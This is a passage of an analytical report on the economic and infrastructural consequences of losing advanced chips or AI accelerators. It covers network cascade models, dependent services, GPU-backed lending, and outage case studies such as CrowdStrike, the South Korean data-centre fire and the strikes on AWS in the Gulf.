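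Disabling all advanced chips would begin as a common-mode failure. A bank and a hospital in the same town would lose their servers at the same moment, without either causing the other's failure. A cascade could follow, in which the bank can't pay a haulage firm, the firm stops delivering, and the hospital runs out of dressings ten days later.

Someone with a good inventory could predict much of the common-mode part, because it depends on which machines contain the chips. To predict the cascade, they would also need to know how the organisations depend on each other and how long their stocks would last. The two also need different protection. A month's supply of dressings would stop the haulage firm's failure from affecting the hospital, but the hospital would still need a fallback for its servers that works without advanced chips. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that fallbacks which appear separate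 may rely on the same communications or infrastructure and fail together. For example, if a hospital has five fallbacks that all need a working mobile network, losing that network would disable all five.

The expected losses of several sectors add up to the expected total, even if the sectors tend to fail together. The sum is wrong when each sector's loss is estimated as though the others were still running. If a study of hospitals assumes that banks work, and a study of banks assumes that hospitals work, their combined total will be too low for an event that stops both, because each failure makes the other's losses worse.

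The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why cascades can surprise even the people who run a system every day. In a complex system, such as a nuclear power station, parts can interact in ways operators did not plan and cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so closely that nobody has time to stop a failure from spreading. Perrow called serious accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because he thought they would happen sooner or later, however careful the staff were.

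Some parts of an economy are tightly coupled and others are loosely coupled. A pharmacy that gets its insulin every morning depends closely on its wholesaler, while one with six weeks' stock has time to look for another supplier. Perrow's argument doesn't predict which interaction will cause trouble or how likely trouble is.

### A model of collapse

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, put the cascade into mathematical form in a preprint of a paper that appeared in 2010. Their model works like this:

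1. Two networks have the same number of nodes. One might consist of power stations and the other of the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the same station.
2. A random fraction of the stations fails, and so do their partner computers.
3. The remaining stations may now form separate clusters. Only those in the main cluster keep working. The rest fail and take their computers with them.
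4. With those computers gone, the computer network splits up as well, and more stations fail. This continues until a stable core remains or nothing does.

A coupled pair of randomly wired networks with an average of $k$ links per node collapses if the fraction of nodes that survives the initial failure is below about $2.45/k$. For a single network, the threshold is $1/k$. With four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75 per cent of its nodes before its main cluster disappears, but the coupled pair collapses after a loss of about 39 per cent.

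The coupled pair also collapses suddenly. With four links per node, about 31 per cent of the nodes still work just above the threshold, and practically none just below it. By contrast, a single network loses its main cluster gradually (*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, 2020). In networks of finite size, the outcome near the threshold depends on chance, so the same initial loss may leave one system largely working and destroy a seemingly identical one. This resembles the town of 100 households, where a tiny difference in one household's behaviour determined whether the shops emptied.

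Hubs, the nodes with very many links, make a single network sturdier against random failures, but they weaken coupled networks because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner that fails early.

Real infrastructure breaks most of the model's assumptions. Engineers do not wire power grids at random, and a hospital with its own generator can keep working after it loses its connection to the main grid. Stations also do not each depend on exactly one computer. *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations* (2010) relaxes this last assumption by letting a node work as long as one of its supporters does, which makes nodes with several supporters harder to bring down. People also repair things, but *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (2015) noted that researchers had not yet considered repair during a cascade. The 39 per cent figure therefore does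 not predict how any actual grid would behave. Even so, two real systems that depend on each other can probably be much more fragile than studying either one separately would suggest.

*Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks* (2020) finds only limited evidence that failures jump directly from one network to another. The standard real example is the Italian blackout of 2003, in which failed power stations damaged the communications that controlled the grid, and the grid broke up further. The paper finds much better evidence that networks depend on each other for repairs. After Hurricane Sandy struck the United States in 2012, observers recorded at least 85 cases in which one system's recovery depended on another's. If the same is true of lost chips, a forecaster should expect longer outages more than a rapid chain of new ones. A crew that normally restores a substation in a day might need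 two weeks without phones or a way to order parts.

Bankruptcy can also spread losses. In his essay for EconomicDynamics, Baqaee notes that many firms must operate above some minimum scale to survive, so one firm's failure can bring down both its suppliers and its customers. Such bankruptcies could continue after the machines were working again.

### Substitutes take time

People who expect the economy to cope can fairly object to the 68 per cent fall in the worked example, because elasticities rise with time. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) models failing suppliers on the assumption that firms with physical production cannot replace a missing input in the short term, but accepts that they certainly can once they have adapted their production. Economists who studied the 2011 earthquake in Japan put the short-run elasticity close to zero,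 and the 2022 German debate about doing without Russian gas was largely about how quickly the elasticity would rise.

In the worked example, the loss shrinks quickly as the elasticity rises. If the elasticity is 0.2 for one month, 0.5 for the next five, and 1 for the rest of the year, output is down by 68 per cent in the first month, 8.3 per cent in the next five, and 2.3 per cent after that. The average loss over the year is about 10 per cent, which is still severe, and more than half of it comes in the first month. Treating the first month's loss as permanent would overstate the lasting loss about thirtyfold.

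Losses in the first days could also understate the later damage. A factory with three weeks of parts carries on as usual until they run out, so the worst month may be the second. If all advanced chips fail, people also lose the computers they would have used to find substitutes, so the elasticity of substitution may rise much more slowly.

A substitute for a lost input can arrive too late for people who need that input to survive. Suppose 200 people in a district depend on dialysis, and their clinics get the fluid for it through an automated ordering system. When the system fails, the supplier needs five weeks to organise deliveries by telephone and paper. Deliveries then work nearly as well as before, and the district's output for the year falls by a fraction of a per cent. But most of the patients could not survive five weeks without treatment. To foresee their deaths, a planner would have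 to know how long the supplier would take and how much fluid the clinics had in store.

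## Which services run on advanced chips

A planner could learn a good deal from existing inventories about where people use advanced chips. Regulators record which medical AI products companies may sell, researchers list which firms supply which technology, and central banks estimate how much AI companies have borrowed. However, no public record shows how long a dialysis clinic could manage without its ordering system.

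Some services use an accelerator because their calculations would take far too long on a CPU. Others would run fast enough on a CPU, but the manufacturer wrote the software for a GPU, so they also stop until somebody rewrites and tests the program.

The durations below are rough estimates, since hardly anyone has measured them. Each assumes that the other services in the table still work.

| Use | Main chips | Fallback if they fail | How long the fallback lasts |
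|---|---|---|---|
| CT and MRI images | CPUs; accelerators in many newer scanners | Older methods on CPUs | Indefinitely, with longer scans or poorer images |
| Radiotherapy planning | CPUs; accelerators for speed | Simpler calculations on CPUs | Indefinitely for common treatments |
| AI-enabled medical devices | Varies by product | Clinicians work unaided | Indefinitely, but more slowly |
| Patient records | CPUs | Printed summaries, paper forms | Hours to days |
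| Card payments | CPUs | Offline approval, cash | Hours to days |
| Fraud detection | CPUs; accelerators for larger models | Fixed rules | Weeks |
| Banks' risk calculations | CPUs; accelerators at some banks | Rougher or older figures | Days, in calm markets |
| Weather forecasts | CPUs for most physics-based models; accelerators for AI models | Physics-based models | Indefinitely; about ten days if both kinds fail |
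| Power-grid control | CPUs | Staff at substations | Hours to days |
| Telephone and internet | CPUs and specialised network chips | Radio, remaining copper lines | Indefinitely, for a small share of calls |
| Logistics | CPUs | Telephone, paper, repeat orders | Days for fresh food, weeks for other goods |
| Making new chips | CPUs; accelerators for some steps | Existing designs, slower calculation | Months to years |

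### Medicine

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer works out how dense the body is at each point. The classic method, filtered back projection, sharpens the measurements from each angle and spreads them back across the picture along the X-rays' paths. Ordinary processors handle this easily. Many newer scanners use iterative reconstruction, in which the computer starts with an estimated image, calculates the measurements that image would produce, corrects it against the real measurements and repeats. Others clean up the image with an AI model. These methods produce clear pictures from less radiation, but they take far more calculation, so manufacturers add GPUs. According to HealthTech's *The GPU Shortage in Healthcare* (2024), GPUs have helped with medical imaging for more than two decades.

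A hospital without accelerators could go back to the classic method and accept grainier images or a higher radiation dose, but only if the scanner's software can run that method on a CPU. Otherwise, the scanner produces no images until the manufacturer supplies a new version of the software, even if the mathematics is easy.

MRI is similar. The scanner records radio signals that describe the wave patterns in the image, and a standard calculation, the fast Fourier transform, converts them into the image. This takes about $N\log_2 N$ steps for an image of $N$ points, so a 256 by 256 image takes about a million steps, which a CPU finishes in a few milliseconds. Accelerators help with newer methods that shorten scans by recording only some of the signals and filling in the rest with heavier calculation. Without accelerators, staff would have to go back to recording all the signals. If a department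 could then scan 18 patients a day instead of 30, its waiting list would grow by 60 people every five-day week.

Radiotherapy planners choose the angles and shapes of the beams so that a tumour gets a high dose of radiation and nearby organs a low one. The most accurate dose predictions come from simulating the paths of millions of particles through a scan of the patient. The particles do not affect one another, so accelerator chips can simulate many at once. Hospitals can also use simpler formulas that run on CPUs, as they did for years. Patients halfway through a course of treatment already have a plan, but the treatment machine needs ordinary computers to load it and shape the beam. Losing all advanced chips would therefore interrupt their treatment, and for some fast-growing cancers a gap of a few days lowers the chance of a cure.

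The best-known medical inventory is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list of AI-enabled devices that companies may sell in the United States. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that the list had 1,614 entries after its early September 2026 update. It also cites a count of 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025, of which 1,104, or 76 per cent, were for radiology. A July 2026 study, covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found few such devices in many specialties that treat large numbers of patients.

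A typical product flags scans that seem to show a stroke, so that a radiologist reads them first. If it fails, the radiologist still reads every scan, but may reach the urgent one an hour later. Many such products could probably run on CPUs, and some must have done so from the beginning. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found authorisations going back to 1995, long before anybody used GPUs for AI.

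Electronic patient records run on ordinary processors, so they would keep working if only accelerators failed. Hospitals prepare for interruptions by keeping read-only copies of recent records and a stock of paper forms. If all advanced chips failed, the computers holding those copies would fail too, and staff would have only the paper forms and any records already printed.

### Payments, fraud and risk

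When someone pays by card, the shop's terminal sends a request over a network to the customer's bank, whose computer checks the account and replies. Ordinary processors do this work. If the bank doesn't answer, the card network can often approve the payment on its behalf, and some terminals can approve small amounts without any connection. Both approvals are short-term credit, and banks limit the amounts because nobody has checked that the customer has the money. Cash works for longer, but most people get it from machines that also need the network.

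Some of these processors, like those in phones, have a built-in accelerator. Since 2022, IBM has put one into the main processor of its new mainframes, the large computers on which many banks keep accounts, so that banks can check payments for fraud while approving them. An event that removed every accelerator would stop these mainframes too.

Fraud-detection software scores each payment by comparing it with the customer's habits. Simpler models run on CPUs within milliseconds, while some banks use accelerators for larger ones. A bank that lost its larger model could fall back on fixed rules, such as blocking any foreign payment above 500 dollars. This would work fairly well at first, although it would also block legitimate payments by customers on holiday. Within a few weeks, criminals would learn to keep payments just below the limit.

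Banks also estimate how much they could lose if markets moved against them. A computer draws thousands of possible price changes at random and revalues the bank's holdings under each. The random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of draws. A bank with a hundredth of its usual computing power could therefore use a hundredth of the draws and accept an error ten times as large, or keep the old accuracy and wait a hundred times as long. Neither would do much harm in a quiet week, when the bank might even manage with figures from a few days earlier. But the loss of the world's accelerators would move almost every price at once, so the bank would urgently need new figures and could not rely on the old ones.

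### Loans secured on accelerators

Companies also borrow against accelerators, so destroying the hardware would destroy part of what lenders own. 聯合新聞網's *AI 產業融資風險 聚焦*, a Taiwanese news account of the central bank's latest financial stability report, describes how one such arrangement works:

1. An AI company uses a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, to buy GPUs from a chip supplier.
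2. The vehicle leases the GPUs to the AI company.
3. The vehicle sells securities to investors, backed by the GPUs and the future rent.

The AI company avoids a huge one-off payment and reports less debt. Taiwan's central bank warned that outsiders may find it hard to see how much risk the company has taken on.

Suppose a financing vehicle owes its investors $800 million and owns nothing but GPUs. If its tenant goes bankrupt, the vehicle can lease the GPUs to someone else or sell them. If it gets $500 million for them, the investors lose $300 million. But if the GPUs no longer work, the investors lose the whole $800 million unless an insurer or guarantor pays.

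Guarantors might not be able to cover the losses on chip loans. Wong's *Risks in Wall Street's financing of Nvidia's AI push* describes a reported arrangement in which Broadcom, a chip company, guarantees Anthropic's borrowing for chips. If Anthropic's customers left, the lenders could lease or sell the chips, and Broadcom would cover any shortfall. This promise is reasonable while failures are rare and chips hold some value. If every accelerator failed, the shortfall on each such loan would be the entire remaining debt, and guarantors would have to pay on all of them at once while their own sales and share prices were in turmoil.

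The more familiar danger is a fall in chip prices. *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs* (Kumar, 2026) describes how one default could lead lenders to sell used chips, which would lower the value of other borrowers' collateral and cause more defaults. Destroying chips would not lower prices this way, because lenders could not resell them. If chip production ended but existing chips stayed in use, those chips would become scarce and probably more valuable, which would make these loans safer. An agreed shutdown could cost lenders nearly as much as destruction, because a GPU that nobody may switch on earns no rent and is hard to sell. Governments could prevent much of that loss by compensating the owners.

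There seems to be no published total for debt secured on accelerators. Denar's *Нов тренд во финансирањето*, a Macedonian news article, cites a *Financial Times* report that young cloud companies had borrowed more than 11 billion dollars against their Nvidia chips by late 2024. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* mentions a later, much larger deal, in which SpaceX alone took on 32 billion dollars of debt to pay for access to chips. In Asia, where such lending is still new, Chuang and Liu's *Banks chase risky chip loans* counts roughly 3.8 billion dollars of recent GPU loans to three companies. According to Wong, Nvidia's partnership with Goldman Sachs and other institutions could provide up to 500 billion dollars for AI infrastructure.

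As of July 2026, most of the debt that companies had issued for AI paid for data-centre buildings and facilities, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank also cites a JP Morgan estimate that AI chips may need more than 2 trillion dollars of funding over the next five years. A data centre designed for accelerators would have few possible tenants if no accelerators existed, so a planner who counted only the loans secured on chips would miss the loans on buildings that are also at risk.

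More debt might be in danger. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* covers the October 2026 stability report of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF found that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, now account for 10 per cent of the bonds issued worldwide by borrowers with good credit ratings, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024. Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish account of the same report, adds that in 14 deals since 2023, investors, mostly hyperscalers, put about 300 billion dollars of equity into AI companies, alongside 650 billion of debt. In return, the AI companies promised them future business worth 1.4 trillion.

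The European Central Bank (ECB) estimated that large technology companies had more than 4 trillion dollars in off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. Only part of this would become losses if accelerators disappeared, because a commitment may be a promise to rent or buy something that would no longer be available. The size of the losses would depend on the wording of thousands of contracts.

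The ECB also noted that many of the debts outlast the useful life of the advanced chips they pay for. Denar estimates that a GPU loses half its value in three years and may keep only 20 per cent after five. If an owner buys a 100-dollar GPU with an 80-dollar loan repaid evenly over ten years, then after five years the owner still owes 40 dollars on a chip worth 20. Destroying the chip at that point would remove the backing for only 20 dollars of debt, while destroying it when new would remove the backing for the whole loan.

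Banks are probably not the weakest point, since Realtid reports that the ECB considered them well prepared and saw more danger in investment funds and hedge funds. In a Bank of England scenario where investors lose confidence in AI profits, US share prices fall by 45 per cent over six quarters, companies everywhere pay more to borrow, and British output falls by 2.2 percentage points. The Bank judged that earlier stress tests, which British banks had withstood, covered an economic shock of this size.

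That scenario is milder than the loss of all accelerators, because the chips keep running and investors have a year and a half to adjust. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies that accounts for about half the value of the world's shares. AI companies are therefore worth roughly a quarter of all shares, and investors might try to sell many of their AI shares within days. The Bank also warned that financial firms may not know all their direct and indirect exposures to AI, in which case a planner would be unlikely to find them in the firms' accounts.

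### Weather, electricity and telephones

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, has had an AI model in regular operation since February 2025. Older models divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations of physics for each one. The AI model was trained on past weather data to predict conditions six hours ahead. Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, and 40 rounds produce a ten-day forecast.

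ECMWF still runs its physics-based model on a supercomputer with ordinary processors (CPUs). If the accelerators failed, forecasters could use that model the same day, with some loss of accuracy. If the CPUs failed, both kinds of forecast would stop, because the AI model starts from an estimate of the current weather that the physics-based system prepares from observations. The last forecast issued would be of some use for about ten days.

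Some physics-based forecasts also depend on accelerators. Switzerland's weather service has used GPUs since 2016 to run its detailed forecasts for the Alps. Without GPUs, it would have to use ECMWF's coarser forecasts or move its own model to CPUs. In the meantime, flood warnings for mountain valleys might be less precise.

Power grids hardly need accelerators, except to improve some forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. Control-room computers with ordinary processors collect measurements, work out how much power each line carries, and check whether the grid could withstand the loss of any one line. If all advanced chips failed, the computers in both the main and backup control rooms would stop working. Most of the simpler devices that disconnect damaged lines would still work. Utilities could send staff to substations to operate switches by hand, but without an overview of the grid they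 would have to keep wide safety margins and perhaps cut off some customers.

Losing accelerators could disturb even a grid that uses none itself, because data centres use so much electricity. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia led dozens of data centres to switch to backup supplies almost at once. This left the grid with too much power, and its operators had to reduce generation. If accelerators failed everywhere, the same thing would happen on a larger scale in every region with big data centres. Grid operators have long prepared to lose a large power station suddenly, but they have much less practice at losing that much demand.

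Telephone and internet companies use ordinary servers together with specialised chips that direct traffic or process radio signals. Many of the chips in this equipment are advanced, but few are AI accelerators, so customers would notice little if only accelerators failed. If all advanced chips failed, most mobile calls and internet traffic would stop. The traditional fallback is the copper telephone line, which draws its power from the exchange, but many countries are closing their copper networks because few people still use them.

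Radio sets with simple chips would still work, but few people own them, so most fallbacks that rely on a telephone would also fail.

### Supplies, and the making of new chips

Supermarkets use software to count what they sell, predict the next day's demand and send orders to a warehouse, where another program plans the lorries' routes. Nearly all of this can run on CPUs. Some companies predict demand using accelerators, and without them would order too many strawberries on some days and too few on others. If all advanced chips failed, a shop could repeat last week's order, provided it could still contact the warehouse.

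If its computers stopped working, a warehouse might not be able to find the medicines that a hospital needs. Some large warehouses save space by putting each item on whichever shelf is free, and only the computer has a record of where everything is. The medicines could be in the building, undamaged, on any of 200,000 shelves.

Recovery would depend on new chips, and designing and making them requires existing ones. Engineers test a design by simulating it on thousands of processors before any factory produces it. They must also prepare masks, the plates that carry the chip's pattern. Light blurs the pattern's tiny shapes during printing, so software calculates a distorted pattern that will print correctly. This takes an enormous amount of computation, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has begun to use Nvidia's GPUs for it. Inside the factory, computers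 direct silicon wafers between machines and adjust each machine as it works.

If only accelerators failed, the loop would do little harm. Factories could keep using the masks they already have, and engineers could prepare new ones on CPUs, as they did until recently. New accelerators could leave the factory within months. That would limit the side effects, but the world would have accelerators again unless somebody stopped factories from making them.

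If all advanced chips failed, the outcome would depend on whether enough computers survived to restart production. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chip industry needs 2 million working processors of its own to make 50 million new ones each quarter. If 1 per cent of its processors survive and output falls in proportion, it makes 500,000 in the first quarter. It keeps them all, which gives it 26 per cent of what it needs. In the next quarter it makes 13 million, far more than the 1.48 million it still lacks. In this example, the industry's need for its own processors delays recovery by about six months.

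A factory cannot make 1 per cent of its normal output with 1 per cent of its computers. If each factory needs nearly all of its computers to make anything, none can start, and the industry's output stays at zero indefinitely. Pooling the surviving computers might help. If 3 per cent of the computers at the OECD's 48 advanced-logic plants survived, there would be enough for one plant. The owners would have to agree on which plant and ship the computers there from several countries. Many would not fit, because they control one particular type of machine.

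The industry could also start again from older technology. Engineers designed each generation of chips on computers that used earlier ones, and the surviving old computers would be better than anything chip designers had in the 1980s. Some older factories still run on such machines and might never stop. Engineers would have to rebuild several generations of equipment, some of which nobody makes any more, but unlike their predecessors they would know that it could be done. We can only guess whether it would take three years or fifteen.

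### What the inventories leave out

Most inventories were made for purposes unrelated to a shutdown. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page describes its list as a guide for developers and a source of transparency. Each entry gives details such as the device's name, its maker and the date of the decision. The list doesn't show how many hospitals use the device, what chip it runs on, or what a doctor would do without it, so a product that one clinic tried and abandoned counts as much as one that every stroke unit in a city relies on.

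In December 2024, the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,016 entries, and for 158 of them the public documents contained no details about the AI. The FDA calls the list "not a comprehensive resource". Because it covers only medical devices, it generally excludes the AI software that writes up doctors' notes. If that software failed, a doctor might spend another hour each evening finishing notes, or see four fewer patients.

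Other inventories list only direct suppliers. In *Sovereignty in the digital era*, Baldoni and Di Luna (2025) list the leading American, European and Chinese providers of ten technologies they consider critical to a country, from chip design to cloud services. They explain in a footnote that they left out key suppliers further back in the supply chain, including the companies that build servers for cloud providers and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the patterns on virtually all advanced chips. The omission is reasonable in a short article, but a planner relying on the list would miss ASML, on which most of the listed chip makers depend.

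A hospital that owns no accelerators may conclude that it would not miss them, even if it relies on them through cloud services. Jon McManus, an executive at the US hospital group Sharp HealthCare, told HealthTech that hospitals without their own AI developers can get many AI tools "almost exclusively" through cloud companies. A hospital that buys three AI products from three companies could still lose all of them at once because, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, several AI models may depend on the same cloud provider or accelerator supplier.

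A planner with access to the contracts could trace many of these links, but some entries would be out of date by the time the work was finished. The FDA's list of AI medical devices, for example, had 1,247 entries in July 2025. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counted 1,524 the following spring, and the September update added another 90, for a total increase of 29 per cent in about fourteen months.

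In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that companies were paying for the AI boom mainly with equity, so a fall in share prices would not necessarily spread through the financial system. But a year later, as Realtid points out, the IMF named growing debt in the AI sector as a danger to world markets. Investment forecasts also went out of date quickly. In December 2025 analysts expected hyperscalers to invest less than 600 billion dollars in 2028, according to the Bank of England, but by July 2026 they expected more than 1 trillion.

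Fallbacks also change, usually without any announcement. When a telephone company closes a copper exchange, losing chips would do more harm than before, even though the inventory of chips stays the same.

### Services older than accelerators

Hospitals, banks, power grids and shops all worked before accelerators were common, and many of their staff remember that time. This is a strong argument for expecting mild consequences if only accelerators were lost. It is strongest for payments, patient records, grid control, telephones and logistics, which still run mainly on ordinary processors and, apart from special cases such as the IBM mainframes, would not need to go back to earlier systems.

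Hospitals could partly return to older methods of medical imaging and radiotherapy. Doctors got good results with them, but hospitals have since come to rely on the speed of the newer methods. A department that once scanned 18 patients a day may now book 30, with no second scanner or evening staff to make up the difference if scans took longer. Some scanners can no longer run the old method without new software. Staff may also be out of practice, which would make the old methods slower than they used to be.

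The argument that the world managed without accelerators twenty years ago does not cover loans secured by GPUs. Hardly anyone had made such loans then, so there were few to go unpaid. If the accelerators vanished now, borrowers would still owe the money.

Hospitals and banks once managed without computers, but they would find it much harder to do so again if all advanced chips failed. They used to have filing rooms, typists and clerks who knew the system, and a bank in 1950 could look up a customer's balance in a ledger. A bank today could buy ledgers and hire clerks, but it would have no balances to write down, because its records are on disks and tapes that people can read only with a working computer.

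## What happened when computers failed or were destroyed

Accidents and attacks have already disabled computers used by hospitals, banks and a national government. Each outage was local or brief, but these cases show whether fallbacks worked when people needed them, which an inventory cannot show. They also let researchers compare what operators expected with what happened. Most of the machines were servers and desktop computers with ordinary processors, so the outages are better evidence about losing all advanced chips than about losing accelerators alone.

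### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike released an update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on large organisations' computers. The update contained a programming error, and millions of Windows computers and servers crashed after installing it. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports closed briefly. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, cites estimates that the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, lost 5 to 10 billion dollars and that health care lost close to 2 billion.

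The update had arrived over the internet, but someone had to go to each computer and fix it by hand. A hospital with 5,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians, each taking 15 minutes per machine, would need more than 62 hours of continuous work, even though the repair is simple and no hardware is broken.

No public body in the United States monitors whether hospitals' computer systems are working. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, could estimate the damage because they were already watching hospitals for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand money. They looked only at organisations that use Epic, a widely used brand of patient-record software, and they checked them in two ways:

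- Every three hours, a program contacted the hospitals' public internet addresses and counted how many answered. If a hospital's count differed from its level over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations (a measure of ordinary variation), they classed it as disrupted.
- Every two and a half hours, another program tried the standard connection through which outside software reads patient records, and noted whether it responded.

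Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34 per cent) showed a disruption. The address count alone identified 460 of them, the record connection alone identified 206, and both identified the other 93. About 58 per cent of the disrupted services recovered within six hours, while about 8 per cent were down for more than 48 hours.

Four researchers then tried to work out what 1,098 affected services did, by visiting their web pages, reading the code behind login screens and searching for other clues. They judged that 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans and for monitoring babies' heartbeats before birth. Another 169 helped to run the hospital, and 58 supported research. The remaining 631 were either irrelevant to care, such as a medical school's donation page, or impossible to identify. (The four figures add up to 1,097, one short of the total.)

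The 169 operational services included staff rotas, security cameras and networked printers. A hospital that loses its electronic records falls back on paper, and may need those printers to produce the forms. Using paper also creates work after the outage. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* describes how the hospital group had to rush to update its electronic records afterwards.

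CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025), the company objected that the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether they used Windows or Falcon, or whether a system that failed to respond was really down. The objection is fair for any one hospital's result, but it doesn't explain why failures of the record connection rose from an average of 6 a day in the previous two weeks to 128 on the day of the update. Tully and colleagues make that comparison only for the record connection. Some hospitals would cross the threshold for the address count on an ordinary day, so the evidence is weaker for the 460 hospitals identified only by the address count.

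A planner with CrowdStrike's customer list could have predicted many of the hospitals the outage would affect, but the list would not have shown what each computer was for. The researchers were still trying to find this out after the outage, and for many services they never found out.

### The fire at South Korea's data centre

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs computer systems for ministries and local governments from three sites. On 26 September 2025, workers at the Daejeon site were replacing a lithium battery in the backup power supply when it exploded, starting a fire that burned for nearly 22 hours.

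A fire at a South Korean data centre destroyed 96 systems, but 647 stopped in total. Air conditioning had failed on the other floors, so operators shut down the remaining 551 systems before they could overheat. The cooling failure therefore accounted for 85 per cent of the systems that stopped. People lost access to the main portal for public services and to online postal services, and *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) lists the emergency call system among those that went offline.

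On Sunday 28 September, the government first estimated that moving the 96 destroyed systems to a site in Daegu might take up to two weeks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government IT Network Recovery May Take '2 Weeks'*. On Monday it raised the estimate to up to a month, because securing the equipment would take two weeks and building the systems on it another two. The 551 undamaged systems were also slow to return, because they could not start until technicians had restored communications and security equipment, and some had links to systems that no longer existed. By the morning of 2 October, 110 of the 647 systems (17 per cent) were working.

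The operators' claims about backups were also misleading. The agency said that it backed up more than 60 per cent of its main systems' data every day, but staff would still have to find or build a server to use the copied data. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server ready to take over, and only 19 had copied storage. None of the 96 systems that burned had a standby server.

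President Lee Jae-myung apologised and said he was surprised that the government had no better backup after similar outages in 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korea faces digital firestorm after data centre blaze*. A backup centre in Gongju had been completed in May 2023 but never opened, and the government left 25.1 billion won (about 18 million dollars) for its equipment unspent in 2024. The agency released figures on standby servers within five days of the fire, so it could presumably have supplied them beforehand. Hayek thought a central office would lack this kind of knowledge, but in this case the government had it in its own files.

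Officials permanently lost the working documents they kept on G-Drive, a shared storage system that had no outside backup because it held so much data and ran so slowly. Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* puts the loss at 858 terabytes and the number of users at 125,000. The Ministry of Personnel Management had reportedly kept all its work there instead of on staff computers, so it lost the most. An official said that final reports should survive in Onnara, the government's document approval system. But Onnara was reportedly among the 96 destroyed systems, so the reports would survive only if its own backups were good.

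The fire also stopped the country's system for reporting infectious diseases, which is close to the example of the contaminated cheese. The system was down for 32 days. Health officials responded as follows:

1. Within hours, they told doctors to report the most dangerous diseases by telephone, through a call centre that normally answered questions from the public.
2. Within a day, they had set up an online form for diseases that doctors must report within 24 hours. Hospitals phoned or faxed their cases to local health centres, whose staff filled in the form.
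3. For diseases such as influenza, which selected clinics report weekly, they sent out a standard spreadsheet for the clinics to complete and upload.

The weekly reports continued to appear throughout the outage. After the system returned, the disease-control agency compared the emergency figures with the official ones for 21 diseases. The temporary form had recorded 3,913 cases, about 95 per cent of the 4,098 in the official records. It had missed about one in eight hepatitis C cases but recorded slightly more cases of one dangerous form of *E. coli* than the official system. Some of the difference probably came from laboratory results that arrived later.

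The agency also calculated a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of figures, but a high correlation doesn't show that the form caught most cases. If the form had missed exactly half the cases of every disease, the correlation would have been 1. The totals are better evidence, and they suggest that the fallback worked much better than anyone would have expected from a list of the lost systems. Nobody measured whether reports arrived more slowly or whether an outbreak spread further as a result.

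The form and the spreadsheets ran on the servers of two private companies, Naver and Google, which the fire had not affected. Officials also had working telephones. If all advanced chips had failed, the people who improvised this system would have had almost none of these tools.

### Strikes on Amazon's data centres

In South Korea the standby servers mostly did not exist. In the Gulf they did, and many services failed anyway.

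Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing from data centres grouped into regions. Each region contains several availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that a customer's service can keep running in one zone if another fails. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another strike landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Kahn, a journalist at Fortune, reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

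AWS had designed the region to survive the loss of one data centre. But the outage spread to a second zone, which the usual precautions did not cover, according to EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service. Backup generators could not keep the first site running because firefighters had cut all power to it, including power from the generators.

Zones protect customers well if they fail for unrelated reasons. As an invented example, suppose each of two zones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, both zones will fail on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. But if half of all failures come from something that affects both zones, such as a war, both will fail about once in 2,000 days, or five and a half years. An engineer who had studied only broken cables and faulty cooling would have had no reason to assume the higher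 rate.

Amazon's estimates of the repair time grew, as the Korean government's had. Amazon first expected to restore connections to the damaged zone in several hours, according to a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The next day it said "at least a day", and by 3 March it expected recovery "to be prolonged", as Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports. The attacks were continuing, and repairing the buildings, power and cooling required permission from local authorities and a judgement that staff would be safe. Water used to fight the fires had done further damage.

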